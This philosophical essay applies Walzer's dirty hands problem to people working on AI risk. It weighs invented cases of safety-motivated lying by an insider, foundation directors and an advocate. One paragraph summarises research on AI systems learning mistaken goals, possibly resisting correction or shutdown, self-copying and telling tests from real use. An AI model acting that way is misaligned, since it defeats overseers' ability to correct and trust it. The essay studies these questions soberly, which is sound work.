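# The dirty hands problem for people working to reduce AI risk

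## What the dirty hands problem is

The dirty hands problem in moral and political philosophy is whether a person can do wrong by doing what is, all things considered, right or necessary. Philosophers say that someone who does so has dirty hands. The standard examples come from politics and war. The problem also applies to people working to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI), since some of them could one day believe that a lie would make everyone safer.

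Machiavelli, Max Weber and Albert Camus all wrote about the problem in some form, but the modern debate starts with *Political Action* (1973), by the American political theorist Michael Walzer. Walzer began from the common belief that nobody succeeds in politics without getting their hands dirty. Sometimes it is right to try to succeed, so it must sometimes be right to get one's hands dirty. But hands get dirty from doing what it is wrong to do. Walzer therefore asked, "how can it be wrong to do what is right?" He took the phrase "dirty hands" from Jean-Paul Sartre's play *Dirty Hands*, in which a Communist leader says that his hands are dirty up to the elbows and asks whether anyone can govern innocently. Walzer answered that he did not think he could govern innocently himself.

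In everyday speech, people use "dirty hands" more loosely. Nick and de Wijze (2023), in *50 Years of Dirty Hands*, separate Walzer's problem from talk of "dirty work" in sewers and abattoirs, and from the complaint that all politicians are crooks. A minister who takes bribes to get rich has clearly done wrong, but the dirty hands problem arises only when a good person has a moral reason for the bad act.

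### Walzer's two examples

Walzer describes a decent man running for office and asks the reader to assume he ought to win. To win, the man must make a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local party organiser who can deliver a district's votes. In return, the boss wants school construction contracts over the next four years. The candidate hates the idea. He puts off his aides when they remind him of it and refuses to work out how the deal would affect the campaign.

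If the candidate is reluctant merely because the ward boss makes him feel unclean, Walzer finds his reluctance uninteresting. But the candidate may have reasons. Some of his supporters back him because they think he would never make such a deal. He may suspect that his ambition, more than the cause, makes the deal tempting. He may fear that making it now will ruin what he hopes to do later, or he may simply think it dishonest. Walzer concludes that people who think the election important enough should still hope he makes the deal, and should want him in particular to make it because he has scruples about it.

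Walzer suspected that readers were too used to political deals to be much troubled by one, so he added a harsher example. A politician wins office during a long colonial war by promising peace and decolonisation. He means it, and he bears no responsibility for the war, which he has always opposed. He travels at once to the colonial capital to open talks with the rebels, but a terrorist campaign is under way there. Officials ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the city. The bombs will go off within twenty-four hours.

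He believes that torture is always wrong, and said so often and angrily during his campaign. He orders it anyway, to save people who might die in the explosions. Walzer adds in a note that the prisoner may have opposed the bombing campaign in the rebels' meetings, and that whatever punishment he deserves, he does not deserve torture.

Nick and de Wijze trace the example to the Algerian War of 1954 to 1962 and to Walzer's impatience with his fellow philosophers. He thought that both those who ruled out torture absolutely and those who weighed its costs and benefits were making the question too easy for themselves.

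Walzer's 1973 paper treats the two examples as the same kind of case, though one concerns building contracts and the other many lives. (He later reserved the idea for dangers close to the destruction of a whole community.) The difference in stakes matters for anyone applying the idea elsewhere, because a lie told at work looks more like the deal with the ward boss than like torture, even when the liar hopes to prevent a catastrophe.

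### The three parts of the claim

Walzer argues that both men did what was right on balance, given the alternatives. He argues that it was also wrong, because the rule against torture or corrupt bargains still applied when they broke it. He also considers the men guilty, whether or not they feel bad.

Much of the argument depends on that last part, which Walzer explains by contrasting the leader who ordered the torture with St Augustine's melancholy soldier. The soldier knows that his war is just but that killing is still terrible. He is sad, but on Augustine's view he has done nothing wrong. Walzer expects more than melancholy from the leader, because the leader committed what Walzer calls a moral crime. The leader's willingness to admit and bear the guilt is the only evidence he can offer that he is still a good man.

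A second comparison helps distinguish guilt from guilty feelings. Armies have sometimes loaded some of a firing squad's rifles with blanks so that no member knows whether he killed anyone. If the execution is not wrong, the men may still feel guilty because the inhibition against killing is so strong, and it is good if the blanks spare them that feeling. But one of them might believe the prisoner is innocent and take part anyway for some overriding political or moral reason. Walzer says that if the blanks comfort this man, he never seriously believed the prisoner was innocent. If he did believe it, he knows he is guilty despite the blanks.

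Many hard or unpleasant choices are not cases of dirty hands because they involve no moral wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* gives the example of a politician who gives a ministry to a competent member of a coalition partner instead of a better qualified friend. The friend has reason to be disappointed, and the politician may find the decision painful, but nobody has done anything immoral. Deceit is a better candidate for dirty hands, since Walzer lists deceit and betrayal among the methods that good people know to be bad before they look at the circumstances.

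Many philosophers have thought that the three parts cannot all be true. According to Nick and de Wijze, Walzer has said that teachers sometimes assigned his paper to first-year students as an example of incoherence.

### Justification and excuse

Part of the difficulty is that people often confuse justifications with excuses. Someone who justifies an act denies that it was wrong: "I pushed him because a car was about to hit him." Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but claims to be less to blame for it: "I shouldn't have shouted, but I hadn't slept for two days." The distinction goes back to the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, though in *A Plea for Excuses* (1961) he described the person making an excuse as denying responsibility for the act. Baron observes in *Excuses, Excuses* that both defences clear a person of blame, and that philosophers have struggled to agree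 on how they differ.

Walzer finds both an excuse and a justification in Hamlet's words to his mother, "I must be cruel only to be kind." The "must" is an excuse, since Hamlet suggests he has no choice. The kindness is a justification, since he expects good to come of what he does. But the justification is incomplete, because Hamlet still calls what he is doing cruel.

A person with dirty hands cannot fully justify her act, because she grants that she did wrong. An excuse does not fit well either, because she acted deliberately and knowingly, and thinks she ought to have done it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as an objection to the whole idea, on the ground that a justified act needs no excuse. Walzer's defenders have to reply that an act can be right on balance without being innocent. At the least, someone could say "it was the right decision" without meaning "I did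 nothing wrong."

### The risk from AI and the people who work on it

Walzer thought politics posed the dilemma most dramatically, but he accepted that people can get their hands dirty in private life too. Most people who work on AI risk hold no public office, but the size of the danger they see might push them towards deception.

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), researchers who fear a catastrophe from AI generally worry that people could use very capable systems as weapons or to build weapons, or that people could lose control of the systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. The fear has a technical basis, because developers train AI systems on examples instead of writing out every rule, and a system can learn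 the wrong lesson. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That mistake was harmless, but a far more capable system with a mistaken goal might resist correction. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes such faults harder to catch. Most of the evidence so far concerns separate abilities that a takeover would need, such as resisting shutdown or self-copying, and does not show that present systems could cause a full loss of control.

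Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Axios reports that Roman Yampolskiy, another safety researcher, puts the risk of catastrophe at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosted Christiano's lectures, gives a figure of 10 to 20% but says that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

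Surveys narrow the range only a little. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. In another survey, which Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only about 3% of over 4,000 researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. The two results are compatible, since a person can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation. But they mean that anyone who lies to prevent a catastrophe is acting on an estimate that many competent colleagues would reject.

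Three groups try to reduce AI risk. Insiders work at AI companies or sit on their boards, and press them to be more cautious. One insider, Anthropic safety executive Evan Hubinger, said in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and that the risk was above 10% over the next decade, according to The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026). Funders are foundations and donors that pay for research, public education and campaigns. One of them, the AI Safety Foundation, is a founding partner of the Toronto lectures, and *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) names the sponsors. Advocates press governments for new rules, which range from modest reporting duties to the treaty that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes. The people in these examples all work openly.

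### Three invented cases

Others with the same aims might choose concealment. Safety-motivated deception means causing others to hold false beliefs, by lying or deliberate concealment, to reduce risk from AI. Keeping a confidence or declining to answer a question does not count unless it leads someone to believe something false. The people in the following cases are imaginary.

**The insider.** A woman runs safety tests at an AI company that is preparing to release a new model. Her managers ask how long an important test will take. She believes one month is enough, but she tells them it needs three because she wants to delay the release. This deceives her managers and anyone who plans around the date they set. She wants the two extra months because somebody might find a dangerous fault in that time, or people outside the company could prepare. She says nothing false about the model itself,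 but she lies about her professional judgement, which is what her managers employ her for.

The directors of a foundation want stricter laws for AI companies, and they think legislators will listen more readily to ordinary citizens than to wealthy donors. They secretly fund a citizens' group that presents itself as independent, hoping to bring about a law that would make a catastrophe less likely. Every argument the group makes about AI may be true, and its members may believe all of it. But the directors deceive the legislators, journalists and members of the public who believe the group is independent, and perhaps its own volunteers, by hiding who pays for it.

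**The advocate.** A campaigner who fears that AI will cause human extinction is trying to win a legislator's support for smaller measures that would lower the risk somewhat, such as a duty on companies to report accidents. The legislator asks her outright whether she is worried about extinction. She says she is not, because she expects the truth would make her sound like a crank. She describes the measures accurately, but she has deceived the legislator about her fears, and the legislator is now weighing her advice with a mistaken idea of why she gives it.

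Walzer built his examples to make the good at stake hard to deny. The reader may assume that the election matters and that the bombs will go off tomorrow, although the prisoner only "probably" knows where they are. The cases of the insider, the directors and the advocate stipulate only that these people have decent motives and sincere beliefs. Whether any of them has dirty hands therefore depends partly on facts about AI, companies and legislatures. If the two extra months would make nobody safer, the insider's lie was not right on balance, and she has simply deceived the people she works for.

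## The view that a necessary lie can be right and still wrong

Suppose the advocate's lie works. The legislator decides that she is not a crank and backs the duty to report accidents, the law passes, and the risk from AI falls a little. Suppose too that the law would have failed if she had answered honestly. Walzer and the philosophers who followed him would say that she chose rightly and still did wrong. To defend this, they have to show that a person can believe both things without contradicting herself, and that the advocate really did do wrong.

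### The charge of contradiction

Saying that a lie was both right and wrong sounds contradictory, and Nick and de Wijze find two arguments behind the charge that it is. Some critics deny that duties ever really conflict. They say that when two duties seem to clash, only one of them applies. Others say that an act cannot be both justified and wrong, all things considered.

Bernard Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, took on the critics who deny that duties conflict, by looking for the exact point at which a contradiction appears. (The essay, "Ethical Consistency", dates from 1965.) Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, gives a simple case to try it on. Mary has promised to meet one friend at the airport at seven o'clock and another friend at the gym at seven o'clock, and the two places are far apart. Call going to the airport A and going to the gym B. Mary can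 say:

1. I ought to do A.
2. I ought to do B.
3. I cannot do both A and B.

She has had an annoying evening, but she has not contradicted herself. To convict her, a critic needs two further principles. One is agglomeration, which combines separate duties into a single duty: if I ought to do A and I ought to do B, then I ought to do A and B. The other is "ought implies can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. By agglomeration, statements 1 and 2 give:

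4. I ought to do both A and B.

By "ought implies can", statement 3 gives:

5. It is not the case that I ought to do both A and B.

Now 4 and 5 contradict each other. Since 3 is a fact about the distance between an airport and a gym, the critic keeps 5 and rejects 4. But 4 followed from 1 and 2, so the critic must also reject one of those and conclude that Mary only ever had one duty.

Williams accepts "ought implies can" here and rejects agglomeration. Mary thinks that she ought to be at the airport and that she ought to be at the gym, but she knows that she cannot be at both and does not think that she ought to be. She can get to either one. Many similar terms also fail to combine. Each of two actions may be sensible when doing both is not, and Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both.

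Williams admits that none of this disproves agglomeration, because "ought" might work differently from "want" and "sensible". He claims only that the principle is not self-evident, and that we should feel free to drop it if that gives us a more realistic picture of moral thinking. A critic who feels sure that duties never conflict has no reason to give in, but now has to argue for agglomeration instead of presenting it as mere logic. That is a much weaker position than having caught somebody in a contradiction.

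Beirlaen thinks that dropping agglomeration altogether is too crude. If Mary had promised to be at the gym at seven and the airport at ten, she ought to do both. In another example, Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. He clearly ought to perform the alternative service, but the standard proof of this first combines his two duties. Beirlaen would therefore let duties combine only when the person can carry out both. This gives the right answer about Smith without implying that Mary ought to be in two places at seven, so it looks like an improvement on Williams that a defender of dirty hands can accept.

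Another argument for dropping one of the duties uses only "ought implies can". If I do B, I will not be able to do A. If I am not able to do A, it is not the case that I ought to do it. So if I do B, it is not the case that I ought to do A. Williams objected that the same reasoning would excuse someone who skipped a duty to indulge what he calls a "gross inclination", since indulging it also makes the duty impossible to fulfil. It follows only that, once I have done B, it makes no sense to tell me to do A now. I may still have been right to think, beforehand, that I ought to do A.

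The advocate's situation looks worse than Mary's, because the advocate seems to have both a duty to tell the lie and a duty not to tell it, which sounds contradictory even without agglomeration. Williams addresses this with the example of Agamemnon, who in Greek tragedy kills his daughter so that his expedition against Troy can go ahead. He ought to further the expedition, and he ought not to kill his daughter. Those duties are consistent, and with better luck he could have met both. Likewise, the advocate ought to do what she can for a law that would make people safer, and she ought to answer the legislator honestly, and she could have done both if the legislator had been more open-minded.

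### "Right" as an answer to the question of what to do

The remaining critics think that an act cannot be wrong if it is justified all things considered. When the advocate asks what she ought to do, she cannot answer both "lie" and "be honest". If she answers "lie", she seems to have decided that her duty to be honest does not apply.

Williams replies that the "ought" in her question is not the moral "ought". He imagines a man with two conflicting duties who asks two friends what he ought to do. One gives moral reasons for carrying out one of the duties. The other tells him to go to the cinema and take a break from morality. Both friends answer his question in the sense he meant, though the second answer is not a moral one. So when the advocate concludes that she ought to lie, she has decided which duty to act on but has not shown that the other duty was an illusion.

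The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dirty hands, makes the charge of contradiction more severe. On his reading, believers in dirty hands mean that the whole act, in its context, is both wrong and not wrong, rather than wrong in some respects and right in others. If they do mean that, Williams's argument cannot remove the contradiction. But they can instead use "right" to mean that the act was the thing to do, and "wrong" to mean that it broke a duty which still applied. That position is less paradoxical than the one Walzer presented, but it is consistent.

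Coady describes another way out of the problem, on which morality is always relevant but some non-moral necessity can occasionally override it. This suits a ruler who puts the survival of the state above morality, but it suits the advocate badly. Her reason for lying is that people might otherwise die, which is a moral reason, so her conflict is between moral considerations.

### Counting the wrong twice

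On Michael Stocker's account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a defeated duty still matters because we count the wrong twice. The advocate first counts her dishonesty while deciding, when she judges that the good the law would do outweighs it. The dishonesty counts again as a feature of what she did, because outweighing it did not remove it.

Stocker calls this double-counting, and it requires two assumptions. The first is that "impossible oughts" carry moral weight. The advocate's duty of honesty is one of these, because she could not meet it while also getting her law. The second is that some judgements about acts need not guide action. "You wronged him" can be true of her even if nobody would advise her to choose differently next time.

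Stocker counts the dishonesty only once in deciding whether to tell the lie, so he does not make the mistake the name suggests, that of an accountant who enters the same cost twice. If he counted it twice in that decision, the lie would have to do twice as much good to be worth telling. A man who borrows money for an operation takes the debt into account when he decides whether to have it, and he still owes the money after deciding that the operation is worth it. In Stocker's view, the dishonesty likewise remains wrong even when the lie is worth telling.

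The comparison is limited because the man with the debt has done nothing wrong. It helps explain how an obligation can survive being outweighed, but it leaves open whether what survives is a wrong. Walzer notices this gap in a footnote, where he reports Robert Nozick's suggestion that what remains after someone breaks a rule for good reasons may be a duty to make reparations. Walzer needs a further argument because he calls what remains guilt, which Nozick does not.

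### From guilt to wrongdoing

The usual argument is that a decent person who told a necessary lie would feel guilty, and that her guilt would be fitting, as fear is fitting when there is danger. On this view, guilt is fitting only when a person has done wrong, so she did wrong by lying.

Williams supports the first part of this by comparing beliefs with desires. Suppose a man believes that a certain person became a minister in October 1964 and also that this person is a Conservative. He then learns that no minister who took office that month was a Conservative. At least one of his beliefs will weaken, and once he decides which one is false, he no longer holds it. But a man who satisfies one of two conflicting desires can go on wanting what he missed. If choosing between duties were like choosing between beliefs, people ought to feel relieved at having avoided a mistake, or pleased with themselves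 for getting the answer right. But people who break a promise for a good reason usually regret it, and they may try to make it up to the person they let down.

Williams argues that this regret can be moral, not just natural distress at having caused pain. His reason is that people can regret breaking a promise as such, which nobody could do without a moral thought about promises. The regret also need not come from worry about having chosen badly, since his Agamemnon lies awake "not because of a doubt, but because of a certainty".

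Walzer objects to a different explanation, which he draws from the utilitarian R. M. Hare. It holds that guilt is useful because people who feel guilty about breaking good rules will break them less often, so we should be glad that they feel it even when they were right to break the rule. Walzer's first objection is that if the advocate came to believe her guilt was merely useful, she would tend to stop feeling it, and it would stop being useful. He also points out that guilt hurts. If she is innocent, her friends should be helping her get over it, and it is odd to recommend that innocent people suffer.

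These are good objections to one theory of guilt, but they do not prove that the advocate is guilty. People who believe they are guilty can be mistaken, and Kai Nielsen, for one, thinks that people in her position are making that mistake.

Coady disputes the inference from feeling bad about an act to having done wrong. A parent may regret having to punish a child by withdrawing privileges without having done anything immoral. Someone who blackmails a vicious criminal into releasing his victim need not even regret it. Remorse is a more moral feeling than regret, but Coady thinks this is a reason to be careful, since we can easily confuse it with discomfort or sorrow at having had to do something. He finds remorse "at best inconclusive" as a test for dirty hands. Fives (2024) similarly argues in *Moral Obligation as a Conclusive Reason* that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone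 should feel regret for not acting on a reason that another reason has defeated.

Stephen de Wijze has tried to describe the feeling more exactly as "tragic remorse", which combines remorse for the violation with a recognition that other people's evil made it necessary. Some people with dirty hands may well feel this, but that does not answer Coady. We have to know that the advocate did something wrong before we can say that she should feel tragic remorse, and not just sadness at a difficult day's work. The argument from guilt seems circular because it was meant to use her feelings to show that she did something wrong.

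### The complaint of the person deceived

A better argument starts with the victim. In *Politics and Moral Character*, Williams gives the example of someone who breaks a routine promise to save a drowning child. The person left waiting should get an explanation, but once he has heard it, he would be unreasonable to go on complaining. Williams thinks many of the disagreeable things politicians do are different, because the victims can still justly complain that the politician lied to them, bullied them or used them, even after he has explained everything and they have understood it. He says we should worry about a politician who cannot see this.

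A major strength of this test is that it does not depend on the liar's feelings. The complaint would be just as valid if she had never felt guilt in her life.

Williams expects the complaint to survive particularly often when somebody has overridden a right for the sake of good consequences, because part of the point of a right is that good consequences cannot simply override it. He also warns that political stakes are often very large, or people can easily think they are, so a small probability of success may seem enough. The victims may then find that someone violated their rights "for the sake of an outside chance". He was not thinking about AI, but the warning applies especially to anyone who believes that human extinction is possible. A one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people works out, on average, at eight thousand lives, and a person could use that figure to justify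 almost any lie to almost anyone.

Coady would say that the test assumes too much. He thinks that most of the things Williams complains of, including lying, are normally wrong but permissible in certain circumstances, and his example is a lie that protects an innocent person from a murderer. If the lie was permissible, perhaps the complaint is just a misunderstanding. The murderer has no complaint, but this seems to be because of what he was going to do with the truth, and most people who might be lied to about AI have no such plans. So the example does not show that the person lied to never has a complaint when the lie is justified.

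### How dirty hands differ from a moral dilemma

In ordinary speech, any difficult choice is a moral dilemma. Philosophers often use the term more narrowly, for a choice in which morality counts equally against both options, so that whatever the person does is unjustified. Coady insists that dirty hands cases are different, because there is one option the person should take. Williams makes much the same distinction. In a tragic case like Agamemnon's, whatever the person does may be wrong, but in political cases it is often quite clear what the politician should do, because such acts are part of the job. Walzer has caused some confusion by calling his problem a dilemma throughout.

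The distinction makes things harder for the advocate. In a true dilemma, she could say that both options were terrible and that nobody could blame her for picking either one, but she has dirty hands only if she was right to lie.

Philosophers disagree about whether her hands would have stayed clean if she had told the truth and lost the law. Nick and de Wijze report that Walzer, in an interview for the fiftieth anniversary of his paper, considered a politician who refuses to order torture that would probably have stopped a bomb. Walzer thought that this politician fails in his responsibility to protect his citizens but keeps his hands clean. Nick disagrees, because she thinks every option in such a situation violates some moral principle or value, so no choice would keep the politician's hands clean.

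For the advocate, Walzer's answer seems the better one. If she had admitted that she feared extinction and the legislator had turned her away, it is hard to name anyone she would have wronged. People hurt in a later accident could regret that the law never passed, but they could hardly complain that she had answered a question honestly. A head of government, whose job is to protect particular people, might be in a different position.

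### The anniversary papers

The interview appeared in a 2023 special issue of *The Journal of Ethics*, along with *Dirty Hands Revisited*, in which Walzer responded to some of his critics. The interview helps clarify how much must be at stake for a case to count as dirty hands, since the stricter threshold in Walzer's later work on war would exclude both the ward boss and the advocate. When de Wijze asked whether the threshold is lower in peacetime, Walzer agreed that it is and added, as Nick and de Wijze quote him, that "the issue is of the same sort". So a small lie told to pass a modest law can still be a case of dirty hands.

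The other contributors disagree about whether someone like the advocate can have dirty hands at all. Giorgini (2023), in *Machiavellian Variations, or When Moral Convictions and Political Duties Collide*, treats the problem as one for politicians, who cannot avoid it because they make the ultimate decisions. He advises people who want clean hands to stay out of politics. Zaibert (2023), in *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands*, accepts that the problem can arise in politics but sees it as a problem about morality in general. If Zaibert is right, the advocate can have dirty hands as easily as a prime minister can. In Nick and de Wijze's summary, Demetris Tillyris argues that theorists have paid too much attention to the powerful and should look at people who use dirty methods in everyday resistance to oppression.

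Lisa Tessman's paper sets a more demanding standard for dirty hands cases. She describes a conflict between agent-relative reasons, such as the advocate's reason not to be a liar herself, and agent-neutral reasons, such as everyone's reason to want fewer people to die. Tessman thinks that choosing between them in a dirty hands case involves an unthinkable and tragic loss. Lying to a legislator about one's fears is shabby, but it hardly seems unthinkable or tragic.

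Philosophers already disagree about what makes a person's hands dirty, and their disagreement matters here too. Stocker and de Wijze trace dirty hands to immoral circumstances that other people have created. The advocate would have trouble meeting that condition, because a legislator who finds talk of extinction cranky has not done anything immoral. The advocate might instead blame the companies building dangerous systems, but she would have to show that they are acting wrongly, and it is far from clear that she could. For Nick, a person only has to violate a core moral value, and honesty is presumably one. The advocate's claim to dirty hands is therefore much stronger on Nick's account than on de Wijze's.

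### Whom the advocate has wronged

She has wronged the legislator. He asked her a direct question to learn how to take her advice, and she answered falsely so that he would take it the way she preferred. Colleagues who rely on his word when they vote may also have a grievance, but his is the clearest.

Williams allows that people in politics have to put up with some roughness, which he calls "Truman's kitchen-heat principle". A legislator should therefore expect a campaigner to stress the facts that suit her. But Williams also says that some people inside politics are treated worse than they could reasonably expect. A flat lie in reply to a sincere question about what someone believes is probably worse than a legislator could reasonably expect. He could have checked her claims about accident reporting himself, but he could only find out what she was afraid of by asking her.

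A good outcome would not settle whether the lie was wrong. Walzer discusses a view he finds in the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that a person who does something terrible for a good cause is guilty only if the good result never comes. Walzer replies that the victims may absolve the person when they see the happy result, but that "history has no powers of absolution". If the reporting law one day prevented a disaster, the legislator could forgive the advocate, and he might be glad to. He could also say, without contradiction, that he is pleased the law passed, that he would never have voted for it if she had told him the truth, and that she had no business lying to him.

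## The view that a justified lie leaves no wrong behind

Some philosophers would say that if the advocate's lie really was the best thing she could have done, she did nothing wrong by telling it, and the legislator has nothing left to complain about once he understands her reasons. Some of these philosophers would approve of very few lies, but they all deny that a lie can be both justified and wrong.

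### Nielsen and the lesser evil

Kai Nielsen (2007), in *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands*, argues that people who take horrible measures to avoid even worse evils are not guilty of moral crimes. On his view, when something evil will happen whatever a person does, even if she does nothing, she should choose the least evil option, and in choosing it she does exactly what she ought to do. De Wijze (2022), in *Are 'Dirty Hands' Possible?*, quotes Nielsen's verdict that the lesser evil is what we "through and through ought" to do. Nielsen accepts that the same act would be horribly wrong in normal circumstances, and that it is hard to work out which evil is the lesser and hard to bring oneself to do it. He complains that Walzer adds confusion to a situation that is already difficult enough.

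According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nielsen calls himself a "weak consequentialist" and disavows utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness or best satisfies people's preferences. The difference between the two positions hardly matters for dirty hands. The insider who lies to her managers about how long a test will take may well feel guilty, because she has broken a rule she takes seriously, but Nielsen would say that she isn't guilty.

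De Wijze disagrees with Nielsen, but he sets out the reasoning behind this view carefully. Applied to the insider, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Some reasons count in favour of the lie and some count against it. The two extra months might let someone find a dangerous fault, but she would be deceiving people who rely on her judgement.
2. The reasons on one side can outweigh the reasons on the other.
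3. When she has weighed them all, she reaches a judgement about what to do, all things considered. To call the lie right is to say that this judgement favours it, and to call it wrong is to say that this judgement goes against it.
4. She can reach only one such judgement about one lie.
5. So if the lie was right, it was not wrong.

Believers in dirty hands reject the third step because they also call an act "wrong" if it breaks a duty still in force. De Wijze suspects that people accept the step only because they assume a moral theory exists mainly to tell people how to act. But if "wrong" means only that there was a weighty reason against the lie, Nielsen can agree that the lie was wrong, since he never denied that there was such a reason. He denies that the insider is guilty, and giving "wrong" a second meaning does not show that she is.

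The two sides also agree about many cases. De Wijze imagines promising to take his child to the park and then having to look after someone who is very ill. He thinks he should regret breaking the promise, but that no wrong would remain. He contrasts this with a police chief who threatens to torture a kidnapper to save a child, and who has dirty hands even though the threat is justified. (In a very similar case in Frankfurt in 2002, described in *Dirty Hands Defended* (Eggert 2023), deputy police chief Wolfgang Daschner ordered his subordinates to threaten Magnus Gäfgen, who had kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy and would not say where he was.) To explain the difference, de Wijze borrows Lisa Tessman's distinction between negotiable and non-negotiable moral requirements. A person can fully make up for breaking a negotiable requirement, as a parent might with another outing and an ice cream,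 but not for breaking a non-negotiable one.

Even a leading defender of dirty hands thinks that some justified breaches leave no wrong behind, so he has to say which ones do. The insider's lie seems to fall between the park and the torture threat. The company could in principle recover the money that the two months cost it, but it is harder to see what would give her managers reason to believe her estimates again.

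### Hare and Brandt

Walzer wrote his 1973 paper partly in response to a symposium on the rules of war, to which Thomas Nagel, R. B. Brandt and R. M. Hare had contributed. Nagel worried that a person could face a choice in which every option was wrong. Brandt and Hare thought this could not really happen, though for different reasons.

Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people rely on simple rules, mostly learned in childhood, such as "don't lie" and "keep your promises". At the critical level, they work out which rules are worth having and what to do when the rules conflict. For Hare, who was a utilitarian, this means asking what would best satisfy everyone's preferences. Someone who feels torn between two duties is thinking at the intuitive level, with rules that nobody designed for her situation. Critical thinking will remove the conflict by showing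 her what to do.

People still need to feel bound by the simple rules. If everyone lied whenever a quick calculation favoured it, they would make many mistakes. It is better to raise people to feel so strongly about lying that they hesitate even when a lie looks useful, and people raised this way will feel guilty when they lie. Walzer quotes Hare's remark that a man who broke such a rule and felt no guilt "would not be such a good man".

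Hare discusses a milder case in a lecture, *Moral Conflicts*. A father has promised his children a picnic but breaks the promise to give a visitor a tour of the colleges. Hare suggests that the father should regret this, just as he would if bad weather had cancelled the picnic. Remorse would be out of place, and so would compunction, which, unlike remorse, a person can feel before the act is over. Up to this point, Hare's view matches de Wijze's view of the trip to the park. But Hare admits that we may feel "a lingering unease", because a father who could break his word to his children without a twinge does not seem a better person for being more rational. A believer in dirty hands might take the twinge as evidence that the father wronged his children, but Hare can explain it as a sign of a good upbringing.

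Brandt's answer, as Walzer reports it, was simpler. He offered guidelines and calculations that would always identify one option as right or show that the choice did not matter. Walzer notes that it is hard to see how anyone could override such rules, because they require only careful calculation. If the insider's rule were "deceive your managers only after carefully establishing that this will do more good than any honest alternative," she could tell her lie without breaking it, and she would have nothing to feel guilty about unless she had been careless. Walzer is more interested in ordinary prohibitions such as "do not lie," which a person can break even when her calculations are perfect.

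### Whether useful guilt can last

Walzer's objection to Hare is only that the more fully people accept Hare's theory, which treats guilt as merely useful, the less likely they are to feel the guilt it recommends. Suppose a philosopher explains the theory to the insider a week after her lie. If she rejects it, she will go on feeling guilty, which Walzer says is probably the best outcome from a utilitarian point of view. Even if she accepts it, he allows that she may be left with "a kind of superstitious anxiety".

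This is a prediction about psychology, and it may fail for feelings that people acquired early in life. Someone standing on a glass floor can know that it is safe and still be frightened. Hare similarly thinks that our early training can make us feel compunction when it is wholly absurd to do so.

Even if Walzer's prediction is correct, it shows only that Hare's theory might be bad to teach, not that it is false. Telling a patient that a pill contains only sugar may weaken its effect, but the statement is still true. A utilitarian could accept Walzer's point and recommend keeping the theory from people who need to feel guilty. In the insider's case that would be awkward, because it would mean misleading her about whether she was wrong to mislead her managers.

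Walzer uses the example of a firing squad, with blanks in some of the rifles, to try to show that some guilt is more than a trained inhibition. The example works well against the view that all guilt over a justified act is inhibition. A man who thinks the prisoner is innocent, but takes part for some overriding reason, feels guilty because of that belief, and the blanks do not change what he believes.

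The example is less effective against Nielsen. Walzer asks readers to assume that the man is right about the prisoner and declines to suggest what the overriding reason might be, which Nielsen would want to know. If taking part really was the lesser evil, Nielsen would say that the man sincerely believes he is guilty but is mistaken. So the example separates two kinds of guilty feeling, but it does not show that someone who has either kind after a justified act is ever actually guilty.

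The insider's managers could set up something like the firing squad without meaning to. Suppose they ask five people how long the test will take and plan around the longest estimate, without telling anyone whose it was. The insider may never learn whether her lie caused the delay. That could relieve some of her worry about what the delay cost the company. It should not relieve any guilt she feels about lying, because she knows she lied, whichever estimate they used.

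### Ross and threshold deontology

People who reject consequentialism can also think that a justified lie leaves no wrong behind. The British philosopher W. D. Ross believed that we have several different duties, and that doing good is only one of them. In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, he considers a person who breaks a promise in order to relieve someone's distress. He thinks this can be right because relieving distress is "more of a duty" in the circumstances, not because it produces more good. If Ross could do equal good by keeping a promise or by helping someone to whom he had promised nothing, he would not hesitate to keep the promise.

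Ross calls these prima facie duties, meaning things that tend to be our duty. The insider has a prima facie duty not to deceive her managers and another to protect people from harm. Her actual duty is whichever is weightier in her situation.

Threshold deontologists treat a prohibition as binding until the harm of obeying it passes a very high level. A simple consequentialist would tell a lie that would do slightly more good than harm. A threshold deontologist would refuse, and might still refuse if the lie would do ten times as much good as harm. De Wijze thinks that this position ultimately collapses into consequentialism, because it lets good results outweigh even respect for persons. That conclusion seems hasty, because someone who would lie only to prevent a catastrophe will refuse most of the lies that a consequentialist would tell.

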